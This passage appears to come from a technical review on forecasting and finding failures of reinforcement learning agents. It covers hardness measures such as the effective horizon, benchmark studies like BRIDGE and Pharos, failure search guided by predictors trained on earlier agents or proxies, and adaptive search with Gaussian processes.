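Laidlaw and colleagues looked for a measure that accounts for hints about which action is best. An agent that acts at random still earns some reward in many environments, and its average return after each possible first action may reveal the best one. They built a simple algorithm on this idea, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), which works in deterministic environments, where the same actions always lead to the same result.

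1. At the current step, GORP lists every possible sequence of the next k actions. There are A^k of them.
2. For each sequence, it plays m episodes. In each one it repeats the actions it has already settled on, plays the sequence, and then acts at random until the episode ends. This last part is a random rollout.
3. It averages the m returns for each sequence.
4. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step.

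GORP does this for T steps, with A^k sequences at each step, m episodes per sequence and T steps per episode. The total is T²A^k m steps, which equals T²A^(k + log_A m). The effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m that gives GORP at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. GORP's sample complexity, the number of steps it needs, is therefore T²A^H. In the worst-case formula, the exponent is T, the full length of the episode.

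GORP needs more rollouts when the actions' average returns are closer together. Laidlaw and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of rollouts, m, for environments that have no negative rewards and where k steps of look-ahead are enough. For k = 1, the bound is the largest value of Q·V*/Δ² among the states that an optimal policy visits, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here Q is the average return after an action if the agent then acts at random, V* is the average return if the agent acts optimally, and Δ is the difference between the highest Q and the next highest.

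In the environment where only one sequence of actions is rewarded, an agent that makes the right first move and then acts at random completes the sequence with probability A^−(T−1). Q and Δ both equal this probability and V* is 1, so m is about A^(T−1) and H is about 1 + (T − 1) = T. Looking ahead and sampling therefore have no advantage over trying every sequence.

Suppose instead that the environment has dense rewards, paying 1 for each correct action until the first mistake and nothing afterwards. Then Q is at most 2, Δ is at least 1 and V* is T, so H is at most about 1 + log_A T. With four actions and ten steps, this bound is 2.7. The true value is lower. The right action always earns at least 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so a single rollout per action is enough to tell them apart, and H is exactly 1.

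| Environment with 4 actions and 10 steps | Look-ahead k | Rollouts m | H | Steps, T²A^H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence pays 1 at the end | 1 | about 262,000 | about 10 | about 105 million |
| Each correct action pays 1 until the first mistake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| The same, with the total paid at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 400 |
| One sequence pays 1 at the end, but a wrong first action pays 0.75 at once | 10 | 1 | 10 | about 105 million |

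Delaying the rewards makes no difference to GORP, because it adds up the rewards of the whole episode. The first environment is hard because partial progress earns nothing. In the last environment, the immediate reward of 0.75 is a decoy. Even after nine correct actions, a random tenth action earns only 0.25 on average, so GORP chooses the decoy unless it looks ahead all ten steps.

The diameter is the same in all four environments because they differ only in their rewards. The bad-policy density is also the same if τ is just below the best possible return, because only one sequence in 1,048,576 has a return above τ. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that extra rewards for partial progress can make learning much easier without changing the density. The suboptimality gaps do differ, and the sum of 1/Δ is 30 in the first environment, about 9 in the second and third, and 33 in the last. The sum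 is therefore higher in the two hard environments, but it greatly understates how much harder they are for GORP.

### A test on 155 environments

To test the effective horizon on real benchmarks, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a set of complete tables for 155 deterministic environments. It covers 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. The environments have 3 to 18 actions, episodes of 10 to 200 steps, and from tens to tens of millions of states.

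The researchers trained two standard algorithms for 5 million steps in each environment and counted a success if the algorithm found an optimal policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly, succeeded in 95 environments. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the return of each action, succeeded in 117.

They first checked whether an agent acts optimally if it always picks the action with the highest average return under random play.

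| Is it optimal to pick the best action under random play? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

PPO solved 77% of the environments with this property and 29% of those without it. Predicting that PPO will succeed only where the property holds is correct for 75% of environments, compared with 61% for always predicting success. This rule predicts failure for 51 environments, and PPO failed in 36 of them, but the rule misses 24 other failures.

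The effective horizon gives a better forecast. The predicted number of training steps is T²A^H, and if the tester forecasts failure whenever this number is above a cut-off, the forecast is right for 86% of the environments. That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the cut-off is the one that worked best on these same environments. The predicted number has an AUROC of 0.92, which is the chance that it is higher for a randomly chosen failure than for a randomly chosen success. A coin flip would score 0.5, the worst-case formula scored 0.57, and none of the other earlier formulas scored above 0.78. Predicting PPO's result from DQN's training run was right 85% of the time, so forecasting from the table was about as accurate as training a different algorithm.

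Accuracy is also a poor guide when failures are rare. In the maze family, where 2% of the mazes are bad, always predicting success is right 98% of the time but finds none of the bad mazes. A better measure is how much more common failures are among the flagged environments than in the whole family. If the yes-or-no property had the same error rates in the mazes as in BRIDGE, it would flag 12 of the 20 bad mazes and about 155 of the others. Twenty random picks from the flagged mazes would miss every bad maze 22% of the time, compared with 67% for 20 picks from the whole family.

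The error rates may be worse within one family of environments, because its members resemble each other more than an Atari game resembles a grid world. Laidlaw and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They made 77 versions of the MiniGrid environments with extra rewards for progress and predicted how much the extra rewards would speed up or slow down learning. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, an older formula that ignores rewards beyond a fixed window did better, at 0.70.

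### When actions have random results

GORP has to return to the same state repeatedly, which it can't do reliably if actions have random results. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added a 25% chance at every step that the environment repeats the agent's previous action. GORP then solved only 26 of the 155 environments.

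Their replacement, SQIRL, also explores at random, but trains a neural network to predict average returns instead of calculating them separately for each state. They redefined the effective horizon as the smallest value of k + log_A(1/Δ²), where A is the number of actions and Δ is the smallest gap between the best and next-best action after k steps of look-ahead. This definition requires returns to lie between 0 and 1. If noise makes the range of possible returns ten times as wide but leaves the original gaps unchanged, rescaling divides every gap by ten. With three actions, this adds log₃ 100 ≈ 4.2 to the effective horizon.

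In more than half of the modified environments, choosing the action that would be best if all later actions were random still achieved at least 95% of the optimal return. PPO solved 96 environments, DQN 76 and SQIRL 69. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

This supports the explanation of why PPO and DQN succeed where they do. It is weaker evidence that a tester could have predicted the failures, because Laidlaw and colleagues ran SQIRL in each environment to find the k and m that worked best there.

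### One number for every algorithm

A hardness measure computed from the environment alone has the same value for every algorithm. At least one of PPO and DQN succeeded in 119 of the BRIDGE environments, and their separate totals imply that only one succeeded in 26 of these. A forecast that uses one cut-off on such a measure for both algorithms must therefore be wrong about one of them in each of the 26. When actions were randomly repeated, the number of environments DQN solved fell from 117 to 76, while the number PPO solved hardly changed.

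In the Colosseum results, which of two environments is harder can depend on the algorithm. Conserva and Rauber scored algorithms by the reward they lost during training, so lower scores are better. In one environment made of connected rooms, a version of Q-learning scored 0.01 and UCRL2, which builds a model of its environment, scored 0.78. In one version of a taxi-driving task, Q-learning scored 0.95 and UCRL2 scored 0.12.

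Ideally, a tester would calculate the probability that a particular algorithm, with particular settings, succeeds in a particular environment within a given number of steps. Zhang, Tang and Yao (2016) define this probability in *Success Probability of Exploration* and derive a formula for it for a simple exploration strategy in chain-shaped environments. They argue that standard guarantees don't establish how likely an algorithm is to succeed in practice. For example, the theory of R-MAX, an algorithm that explores systematically, requires one setting to grow with the size of the task, but practitioners usually fix it at around 10 to 20, values the theory doesn't cover.

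### The cost of the table

Computing the effective horizon exactly requires the result of every action in every state. An environment with 10 million states and six actions has 60 million results, 12 times the number of steps PPO trained for in BRIDGE. Each result takes less computation than a training step because there is no network to update, but memory is also a constraint. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, estimate that just keeping track of 100 million visited states takes more than 30 gigabytes. Calculating the measures then takes further computation. According to the growth rates that Conserva and Rauber give, an environment with ten times as many states takes about 100 times as much work to find the gaps and about 3,000 times as much to find the diameter.

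Laidlaw and colleagues shortened the episodes of some environments to keep the tables manageable, and could not build tables for full-length Atari games. For those games they ran GORP itself, which did better than both PPO and DQN in two of seven games and better than only one of them in three more. But a tester who does this is running a system that needs less compute, instead of analysing the environment.

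For small mazes, the table takes very little compute. On a grid of 13 by 13 cells, an agent that can face four ways has at most 676 states. With three actions (move forward, turn left, turn right), the table has about 2,000 results per maze, or 2 million for all 1,000 mazes. A single training run of 500 million steps, like those in *CRAX*, takes about 250 times as many steps. The tester in the running example can therefore calculate the exact effective horizon of every maze and still have the whole budget of 100 runs.

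### The same environment as numbers or as pixels

A table lists the states but not how they look to the agent. An agent playing Freeway might receive a list of numbers, such as the positions of the cars, or an image of the screen. The table is the same in both cases, and so are the diameter, the gaps and the effective horizon.

Conserva and colleagues built a software library, Pharos, that can switch between the two while leaving the rest of the environment unchanged. They trained DQN on variants of four environments, with five seeds each. Plain grids and Frozen Lake, a grid with penalty squares, had fewer than 100 states. The other two environments were versions of Freeway and Breakout with millions of states. Training lasted 50,000 steps in the small environments and 600,000 in the large ones.

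DQN lost more reward over training with images than with vectors in the plain grids, but the reverse was true in Freeway and Breakout. Conserva and colleagues suggest that neural networks may be poorly suited to the long lists of numbers needed to describe many objects, whereas a plain grid needs only two coordinates.

They then fitted linear models that predicted DQN's loss from the effective horizon, the gaps, the diameter, the type of environment and, where it varied, the type of observation. R², the share of the variation in loss that a model accounts for, was only 0.09 for a single model of all the data. Separate models for vector and image observations reached 0.6 and 0.3. With a separate model for each type of environment, R² was 0.96 for Frozen Lake, 0.92 for Breakout, 0.67 for Freeway and 0.42 for the plain grids. In Freeway, the only statistically significant predictor was whether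 DQN received vectors or images.

The figure of 0.09 probably makes the hardness measures look worse than they are. The single model assumes that switching to images changes the loss by the same amount everywhere, although images made the grids harder and the large games easier. The model for images alone avoids this problem, but its fit is still poor.

The results from Pharos (0.09) and BRIDGE (0.92) conflict less than they appear to, because the two papers predicted different things. BRIDGE predicted whether an algorithm would solve an environment within 5 million steps, and its environments ranged from trivial to hopeless. Pharos predicted how much reward DQN would lose in variants of just four environments. A measure can separate easy environments from hopeless ones and still rank similar environments badly, as happened with the modified MiniGrid rewards. BRIDGE also has no option to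 change the observations, so its results can't show how much observations matter.

The studies differ on whether the table contains enough information to predict difficulty. Pharos shows that two environments with identical tables can differ greatly in difficulty, and no measure based on the table can predict that difference. Laidlaw and colleagues accept that the effective horizon leaves out generalisation, the ability to reuse what worked in one state in similar states. This omission matters less when comparing environments within a family that presents all its states in the same form. Even so, the fits for vectors and images suggest that a ranking of mazes is more reliable when the agent receives coordinates than when it receives images.

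### Measures that include what the agent sees

Some theoretical measures do depend on the observations. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a family of these, including Bellman rank and bilinear rank, which replace the number of states with quantities that depend on the environment and on the functions the agent uses to make predictions. These quantities can be small even when there are very many possible observations. But Conserva and colleagues point out that a related measure, the eluder dimension, can grow exponentially even for a shallow neural network, so in practice all commonly used environments would count as infinitely hard by that measure.

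A more practical approach is to run thousands of untrained networks with random weights. The networks receive the same observations as the real agent, so the results depend on the representation, and no table is needed. Policy information capacity (PIC) measures how strongly the weights determine the return, and policy-optimal information capacity (POIC) measures how strongly they determine whether the agent acts optimally. High values are supposed to indicate an easy environment.

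*Issues with Measuring Task Complexity via Random Policies in Robotic Tasks* (Nkhumise, Talamali and Gilra, 2026) tested both measures on simulated robot arms that had to reach a target. A two-joint arm is harder to control than a one-joint arm, and learning is harder with rewards only at the target than with rewards for getting closer. Yet PIC rated the two-joint arm as easier, and POIC rated the target-only rewards as easier. The researchers suspect that sampling random weights is uninformative when very few settings of the weights solve the task. The measures also required running 10,000 random networks per task, each for at least one episode, while training took only 500 episodes.

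Predictions can be more precise for one algorithm in one kind of environment. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a formula for how well a simple learner does when it observes only part of the state. The researchers then trained PPO with neural networks in the same setting. For agents without memory, the formula predicted how the result would change with λ, which controls how much the agent relies on actual rewards rather than its own predictions. The derivation assumes a linear policy, and the neural networks were tested in only one default environment.

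## Predicting failure from earlier, weaker or cheaper systems

A tester usually has some results to start from. Training an agent takes thousands of episodes, and the training log records which of them ended in failure. The developers may also have older or smaller versions of the agent, or a simulator of the robot they want to test. Any of these can serve as a proxy system, which is a weaker or easier-to-test system whose failures are evidence about the system under test. This evidence reflects what a neural network does with real observations, unlike a hardness measure computed from a table.

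### Learning from an agent's own past

The direct way to predict where an agent fails is to run it from many random starting conditions and train a classifier on the results, but this requires enough failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing. After about 300,000 episodes of training, it fell roughly once in 110,000 episodes. Running it for another 300,000 would produce about three falls, too few to train the classifier.

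They used the falls from earlier in training instead. For each training episode, they recorded the starting condition x, a description θ of the agent at that point, and whether the agent failed. The description consisted of how far training had progressed and, where training added random noise to the agent's actions, how much noise. They left out the beginning of training, when the agent failed very often, and trained a model to predict the probability of failure, f(x, θ). The search for failures then works as follows:

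1. Draw n random starting conditions (1,000 in a driving task and 10,000 for the humanoid).
2. Compute the predicted probability of failure for each, and run the agent from the one with the highest.
3. If the agent succeeds, draw a new set and repeat.

If the predictor were perfect, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the single worst start. Drawing a new set of starts each time guards against a predictor that is badly wrong about one start.

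A simplified model shows why an agent's earlier failures can help predict its later ones. Suppose the probability that agent θ fails from starting condition x is f(x, θ) = g(x)h(θ), where g depends only on the starting condition and h only on the agent. Training then lowers the probability of failure by the same factor for every starting condition. If an early checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent from partway through training) fails once in 100 episodes and the final agent once in 100,000, then running each for 100,000 episodes gives about 1,000 failures from the checkpoint and one from the final agent. The checkpoint's failures are enough to learn g, which determines how difficult each starting condition is.

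The tester still can't estimate h for the final agent, because that requires seeing it fail, but the tester only needs to rank starts to guide the search. If one start is 50 times as likely as another to make the checkpoint fail, it is also 50 times as likely to make the final agent fail, whatever the value of h. A predictor trained on weaker agents will usually overestimate the final agent's failure rate, but this doesn't harm the search.

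### How much the predictor saved

In the driving task, a car follows a randomly generated track in a racing simulator, and hitting a wall counts as a failure. Uesato and colleagues tested five agents in each task. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure in driving was 5 with the predictor and 1,000 with random starts. For the humanoid, the medians were 33 and 110,000. Random search would have needed 77 hours of computing time to find a fall, while search guided by the predictor needed 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

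A median of 33 episodes still means that the humanoid fell in only about 3% of the selected starts, even though the predictor had rated each one the riskiest of 10,000. This is partly because 10,000 starts often include none that would make the humanoid fall. Selecting one start out of n can raise the failure rate at most n-fold, so with a failure rate of 1 in 110,000, even a perfect predictor would need at least 11 episodes on average.

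| Starts drawn for each humanoid episode | Fewest episodes possible | Median episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 110 | 173 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 33 |
| 100,000 | 1.1 | 11 |

Drawing more starts kept improving the search's result, but the gap between that result and the best possible one grew. The predictor was good at discarding easy starts but less good at identifying the worst of the hard ones.

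Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested the method independently on a simulated car that has to brake before an obstacle. In the harder of their two scenarios, the road had a patch of different friction whose size and position varied. The predictor took 36 episodes on average to find a failure, while random search took 22,252, more than the 15,000 episodes of training.

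The predictor's performance also varied a lot between training runs. Vardhan and Sztipanovits attribute this to uneven progress during training. An agent can get worse for a while and then recover, so its old failures are not always those of a slightly weaker version of the final agent. Limiting the size of each training update helped only a little. Uesato and colleagues saw the same pattern in 50 versions of a humanoid agent saved at regular intervals, where the last version was not the most reliable.

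Vardhan and Sztipanovits therefore fitted a probability distribution to the starting conditions of past failures and drew new tests from it. The tester can add failures from other sources, such as an expert's suggestions, and refit the distribution whenever the search finds a new failure. In one series of ten failures, this method took 6 episodes per failure, compared with 24 for the predictor and about 30,000 for random search. However, a distribution fitted to known failures mostly generates similar ones, and these counts do not show whether the ten failures were distinct problems.

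### Replaying old failures and searching for new ones

A tester can also rerun the final agent, without a predictor, from the starts where it failed during training. Uesato and colleagues tried this, beginning with the most recent failures. For the humanoid, replay needed a median of about 10,000 episodes to find a failure, while random search needed 11 times as many. But replay found no failures for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle every start on the list but still fell from other starts. The driving agents had trained on bends deliberately made sharper than those on the test tracks, so fewer than 20 of the recorded failures were on tracks that could occur in the test. The final agent did not crash on any of these.

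Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, start from old failures to construct new ones. Their tool, Indago, trains a classifier on the training log to predict failure, then changes environments step by step to raise the predicted probability. It runs the agent only in the environment with the highest predicted probability at the end of each search.

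One task is parking a car in a lot with 20 spaces. The parameters are the target space, the occupied spaces, and the car's starting position and direction. Suppose the agent failed during training when another car was parked beside its target space, but now succeeds there. Indago computes how much a small change in each parameter would affect the predicted probability of failure. If the car's direction has the largest effect, Indago turns the car, perhaps until it faces away from the target, and the agent may fail again. Indago can make such changes to one environment at a time, which is called hill climbing, or use a genetic search, which also combines parts of different environments.

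The other two tasks were a walking humanoid and a car on a generated track. Each method proposed 100 environments per task, and the table gives the average number in which the agent failed. The method in the second row adapts the approach of Uesato and colleagues. Both of Indago's searches in the table started from recorded failures.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random environments | 1 | 1 | 1 |
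| Most suspect of many random environments | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic search | 27 | 4 | 42 |

The genetic search found the most failures, but most of its failures in the driving task led to similar trajectories. Hill climbing produced more varied failures, so Biagiola and Tonella prefer it. They also resumed training in the environments where the agents had failed, and the agents learned to succeed in all of them, so none of the failures was due to an impossible environment.

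Indago achieved this with a poor classifier. On held-out data from the parking log, only 24% of the environments the classifier flagged were failures (its precision), and it flagged only 17% of the failures (its recall). The figures for driving were 25% and 12%. The logs contained only about 200 to 270 failures per task after the researchers removed the first 30% of training. As with the humanoid, a rough ranking was enough to beat random testing.

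Replay did well in one case, parking, where rerunning the recorded failures produced 31 failures, more than either search in the table. To see what happens when replay stops working, Biagiola and Tonella trained new agents in easier environments, so that the final agents could handle most of their recorded failures. Replay then found only one failure in parking, one with the humanoid and two in driving, while hill climbing from random environments found three in each task.

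The parking and driving logs now contained fewer than 20 failures each, so the researchers also trained a model on measures of near misses, such as how far the car had strayed from the centre of the track. Searching with this model found 3, 12 and 10 failures in the three tasks. A tester who logs such a score in every training episode therefore has data for predicting failures even when the agent has hardly ever failed.

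### Combining a proxy with runs of the target

A simulator or an older system can generate results in large numbers, but its failures may not be those of the system under test, which this literature calls the target. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, combine many runs of a proxy with a few runs of the target. Their four tasks use different kinds of proxy:

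| Task | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, planning a car's route | Playback of recorded drives | Simulation in which the planner's actions affect what happens next |
| SIMPLER, a robot arm picking up a can | One photorealistic simulator | Another simulator with different visuals and more visual noise |
| Quadruped, a walking robot following speed commands | Simulated robot with a learned controller | Physical robot with its built-in controller |
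| KITTI, detecting vehicles | Synthetic copies of street scenes | Recordings of real streets |

The method first trains a surrogate on the few target runs available, to predict how badly the target will do in a scenario. It then adjusts the surrogate's predictions with a control variate, a statistical technique that uses a quantity that is easy to measure to reduce the noise in the estimate of a related one. For a candidate scenario x, the method takes n nearby scenarios with both a surrogate prediction ŷ and a proxy result s, and k further nearby scenarios with only a proxy result. The estimated severity of failure at x is

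μ(x) = mean of ŷ over the n scenarios − β × (mean of s over the n scenarios − mean of s over the k scenarios)

where β = k/(n + k) × Cov(ŷ, s)/Var(s).

Suppose that n is 10, k is 90 and β is 0.5. Higher numbers mean worse failures. The surrogate predicts an average severity of 0.5 in the ten scenarios, and the proxy averages 0.4 in those ten and 0.6 in the other 90. The ten scenarios were apparently easier than average for the area, so the method raises the estimate to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.6.

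The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the proxy's results. The correction multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ²k/(n + k). With n = 10 and k = 90, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance by 22.5%, and a correlation of 0.15 reduces it by 2%.

The values of ŷ are predictions of what target runs would show, and Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the correction does not reduce any bias in the surrogate. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that the target is safe in some area, extra proxy runs there can make the estimate steadier, but only target runs can reveal the mistake.

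The method also favours unfamiliar scenarios, because choosing only those with the highest estimated severity would tend to find the same failure repeatedly. It groups the scenarios already tested into clusters and gives a high score to candidates that lie far from every cluster or between clusters. Formally, the score is the mutual information between a scenario's cluster and whether testing it would extend the area covered. The method takes the candidates with the highest scores and keeps those whose estimated severity exceeds a threshold. It then runs the target on a varied batch of these and retrains the surrogate.

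Parashar and colleagues report finding up to twice as many failures as the methods they compared against, but the gain was often smaller. In nuPlan, about 32% of the selected tests were failures, compared with 21% to 23% of random tests. In 30 tests on the physical robot, the method found failures in about 60% and its main competitor in about 50%. The difference was clearer for severe failures, which occurred in about 20% of the method's tests and none of the competitor's.

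In KITTI, where the correlation was about 0.5, using the proxy raised the share of tests that were failures from 14% to 24% for the same number of samples. In nuPlan, where the correlation was about 0.15 in the areas with failures, using it lowered the share slightly, from 35% to 32%, though the failures were a little more varied. Removing the preference for unfamiliar scenarios raised the share in KITTI to at least 30%, but the failures were more alike.

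### Adapting the predictor to each new agent

A predictor trained on one agent's failures may rank starting conditions badly for the next agent. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, measured how much worse the rankings became and tried to improve them during testing. In their three simulated tasks, predators had to catch prey, a group of agents had to reach landmarks without colliding, and a two-legged walker had to cross rough ground.

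Their measure is average precision, which is a predictor's precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the same as the failure rate.

| Predictor | Predators | Landmarks | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one other agent | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Trained on a different other agent | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Trained on the agent under test | 0.15 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

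In the landmarks task, a predictor trained on a different version of the agent under test achieved less than half the average precision of one trained on that agent itself. For the walker, the other agents used different algorithms, yet one of the two predictors lost little performance. Similarity in design is therefore a weak guide to how well a predictor trained on one system's failures will work on another.

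Yang and colleagues offer two ways to adapt the predictor to a new agent. If the tester can run many tests, the predictor keeps training on the new agent's results. With this further training, the average precision of the predictor in the first row was only 0.10, 0.21 and 0.21 in the three tasks after 10,000 tests, but rose to 0.16, 0.59 and 0.27 after 150,000.

The other way suits testers who can run fewer tests. It combines the predictions of several existing predictors and adjusts only the weight each one gets, so there are far fewer numbers to learn. Before any tests, with equal weights, the combination of all three predictors in the table scored 0.13, 0.47 and 0.20. After 10,000 tests, it scored 0.15, 0.54 and 0.22. But one of the three had trained on the agent under test, and a tester facing a new agent wouldn't have such a predictor. The experiment therefore shows that reweighting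 can identify a good predictor among bad ones, but not that it works when every predictor comes from an agent other than the one under test.

In both versions, most tests use starts with a predicted failure probability above 50%, and the rest are random. The random tests correct the predictor where it wrongly predicts success. In the walker task, a predictor that kept training without random tests ended up flagging only 4% of the failures, compared with 27% when a fifth of the tests were random. Yang and colleagues note that random tests will eventually reach every failure but can take a long time to do so. The method updated its predictor only once every 5,000 tests, so a tester with 100 runs would finish before the first update.

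### When failures don't carry over

All of these methods rely on the proxy and the target failing in related ways. Training can break this link by fixing one weakness and leaving another untouched. Suppose that an early checkpoint fails in 10% of episodes in mazes with dense walls and 0.1% in mazes with long corridors. The final agent no longer fails in mazes with dense walls but still fails in 0.1% of episodes with long corridors. A predictor trained on the checkpoint ranks dense mazes first, so the guided search does worse than random search because it focuses on mazes the agent now solves. Alternating guided and random runs limits the damage, since the search then takes at most about twice as long as random search alone. Uesato and colleagues recommend a similar safeguard for estimating failure rates.

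A stronger agent can fail in ways that a weaker one can't. An agent that gets stuck at the first junction of a maze provides no evidence about how a stronger agent would handle the tenth. An agent that has learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese fails because it navigates well, while a half-trained version that wanders may find the cheese by luck. The proxy may also lack the part of the system that causes the problem. For example, an algorithm that uses only real experience can't reveal failures caused by MBPO's synthetic experience.

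Simulators can mispredict failure in both directions. Parashar and colleagues warn that simplified physics can make a scenario look dangerous when the target handles it easily. In SIMPLER, they also found scenes where the robot arm grasped the can in the proxy simulator but not in the target. One method they compared against assumes that every proxy failure is also a target failure, and it missed failures that occurred only in the target.

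Target runs can also have artefacts. The physical robot walked inside a square of cardboard boxes, and the failures occurred when its obstacle avoidance stopped it close to a box. The test recorded these stops as failures to follow the speed command, although the robot had correctly avoided a collision. A tester who wants to know how well the robot walks would have to exclude them.

### Checking a proxy with a few target runs

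If the training log is long enough, a tester can begin checking a proxy without any new runs, by training the predictor on the earlier part of the log and seeing how well it predicts failures in the later part. Biagiola and Tonella instead held out a random sample of the log, which mixes early and late episodes. Their test measures how well the classifier fits the log, but not how well it predicts later failures from earlier ones.

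The next check uses the target itself. In the maze family, the system under test is a learning algorithm, so the proxy has to be another learner. It could be a different algorithm, a smaller network, or the same algorithm with shorter training. In BRIDGE, for example, DQN's results predicted PPO's 85% of the time. Suppose a small network fails in 100 of the 1,000 mazes, including 12 of the 20 where the target fails. The target then fails in 12% of those 100 mazes, compared with about 2% if the two systems' failures were unrelated.

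The tester trains the target in 20 of the flagged mazes. If every run in a bad maze fails and every other run succeeds, a useful proxy leads to two or more failures 74% of the time, and an unrelated one only 6% of the time. Seeing no failures would be evidence against the proxy, because this happens 6% of the time with a useful proxy and 67% of the time with an unrelated one. These runs are also part of the search, so the check adds little work if the proxy is good.

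Chance failures make it hard to tell a useful proxy from an unrelated one. With the failure rates used earlier (60% in bad mazes and 5% elsewhere), the tester should expect 2.3 failed runs with the useful proxy and 1.2 with the unrelated one, a difference too small to rely on. As before, the tester can run extra seeds to find out which failures came from bad mazes, and count only those.

If both systems produce a score instead of a pass or fail, the tester can measure the correlation between their scores, but a few runs give only a rough estimate. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.5 measured in 20 mazes has a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.77, and the interval for a correlation of 0.15 is from −0.31 to 0.56. Twenty mazes are therefore too few to reliably distinguish a proxy like KITTI's from one like nuPlan's. The correlation over the whole family of mazes can also be misleading,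 because two systems may both do well in the same easy mazes but fail in different hard ones.

Failures that occur only in the target are much harder to detect. In this example, 8 of the 900 unflagged mazes are bad, and running the target on 20 of them would find at least one bad maze only about one time in six. A few target runs can show that a proxy's failures carry over, but can't rule out other failures.

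## Choosing the next environment from the results so far

A run in one maze is also evidence about similar mazes. If an algorithm fails in a maze with dense walls and a distant goal, it may well fail in one with slightly sparser walls, and a tester can use this to choose the next run. Adaptive search does so in a loop:

1. Run the algorithm in a few environments spread across the parameter space.
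2. Fit a surrogate to the results. For every other environment, it predicts the result and gives the uncertainty of that prediction.
3. Score those environments with an acquisition rule, a formula that combines the prediction and its uncertainty.
4. Run the algorithm in the environment with the best score, add the result to the others, and go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The loop works only if similar environments tend to give similar results. If they didn't, as in the setting of the no-free-lunch theorem, no method of choosing the next maze would do better than choosing at random.

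The first runs should cover the family evenly. Suppose the 20 bad mazes form a block of two adjacent levels of wall density, two of distance and five of reward noise, and every run there fails. A tester who tries every second level of density and distance and every fifth level of noise needs 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 runs. Exactly one of them lands in the block, wherever the block is, while 50 random mazes miss it more than a third of the time. The tester can then find the edges of the block with about ten more runs, moving one level at a time in each direction from that failure. But if the bad mazes are scattered singly, even spacing has no advantage, and a failure in one maze doesn't help predict failures in its neighbours.

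### Predictions with an uncertainty

The usual surrogate for this loop is a Gaussian process. For each environment, it gives a mean μ as the predicted result and a standard deviation σ as the uncertainty. It starts from an assumption about untested environments, such as that success rates average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each result then shifts the predictions for similar environments and makes them more certain.

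How far a prediction shifts depends on ρ, the assumed correlation between the results in two environments. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, use ρ = exp(−r²). To get r², they divide the difference in each parameter by that parameter's length scale, square it, and add up the squares. The length scale is roughly the distance over which results stay similar. If m and s are the starting mean and standard deviation, one exact result y changes the prediction for another environment to

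μ = m + ρ(y − m), with σ = s√(1 − ρ²)

Suppose the algorithm has a success rate of 0.2 in one maze, and the length scale for wall density is three levels. For a maze whose wall density is one level away, the correlation ρ is 0.89, so the predicted success rate falls from 0.8 to 0.26 and the uncertainty from 0.3 to 0.13. Three levels away, the prediction is 0.58 with an uncertainty of 0.28. Six levels away, the prediction and uncertainty stay close to 0.8 and 0.3.

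With more results, the formula also uses the correlations among the tested mazes, so two runs in nearly identical mazes affect the prediction little more than one run would. The software usually chooses the length scales that make the results so far most probable. When each run gives only a pass or a fail, Moss and colleagues fit the Gaussian process to log-odds and convert its predictions back to probabilities, which keeps them between 0 and 1.

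### Three aims and their acquisition rules

A tester may want to find one failure, find the worst environment, or map the boundary of the failure region. Corso and colleagues call the search for any failure falsification. *Learning compositional models of robot skills for task and motion planning* (2020) points out that mapping a boundary is a different goal from finding the highest value of a function or learning all its values accurately, and needs its own rule. If h is the success rate below which an environment counts as a failure, common rules for the three aims are:

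- To find one failure, run the environment with the highest probability of failure, Φ((h − μ)/σ). Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.
- To find the worst environment, run the one with the lowest lower confidence bound, μ − 1.96σ. This is close to the worst success rate that the results so far leave plausible.
- To map the boundary, run the environment with the highest straddle score, 1.96σ − |μ − h|. The score is positive if the 95% interval around the prediction contains the threshold, so that the environment could plausibly fall on either side.

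The table applies the rules to three mazes with h = 0.5.

| Maze | μ | σ | Probability of failure | Lower confidence bound | Straddle score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.05 | about 0% | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Borderline | 0.55 | 0.10 | 31% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.80 | 0.30 | 16% | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The probability-of-failure rule selects the borderline maze, which is the best choice if the tester has one run left and wants to see a failure. The other two rules select the unfamiliar maze. The algorithm will probably do well there, but the tester knows so little about that maze that the success rate could be very low.

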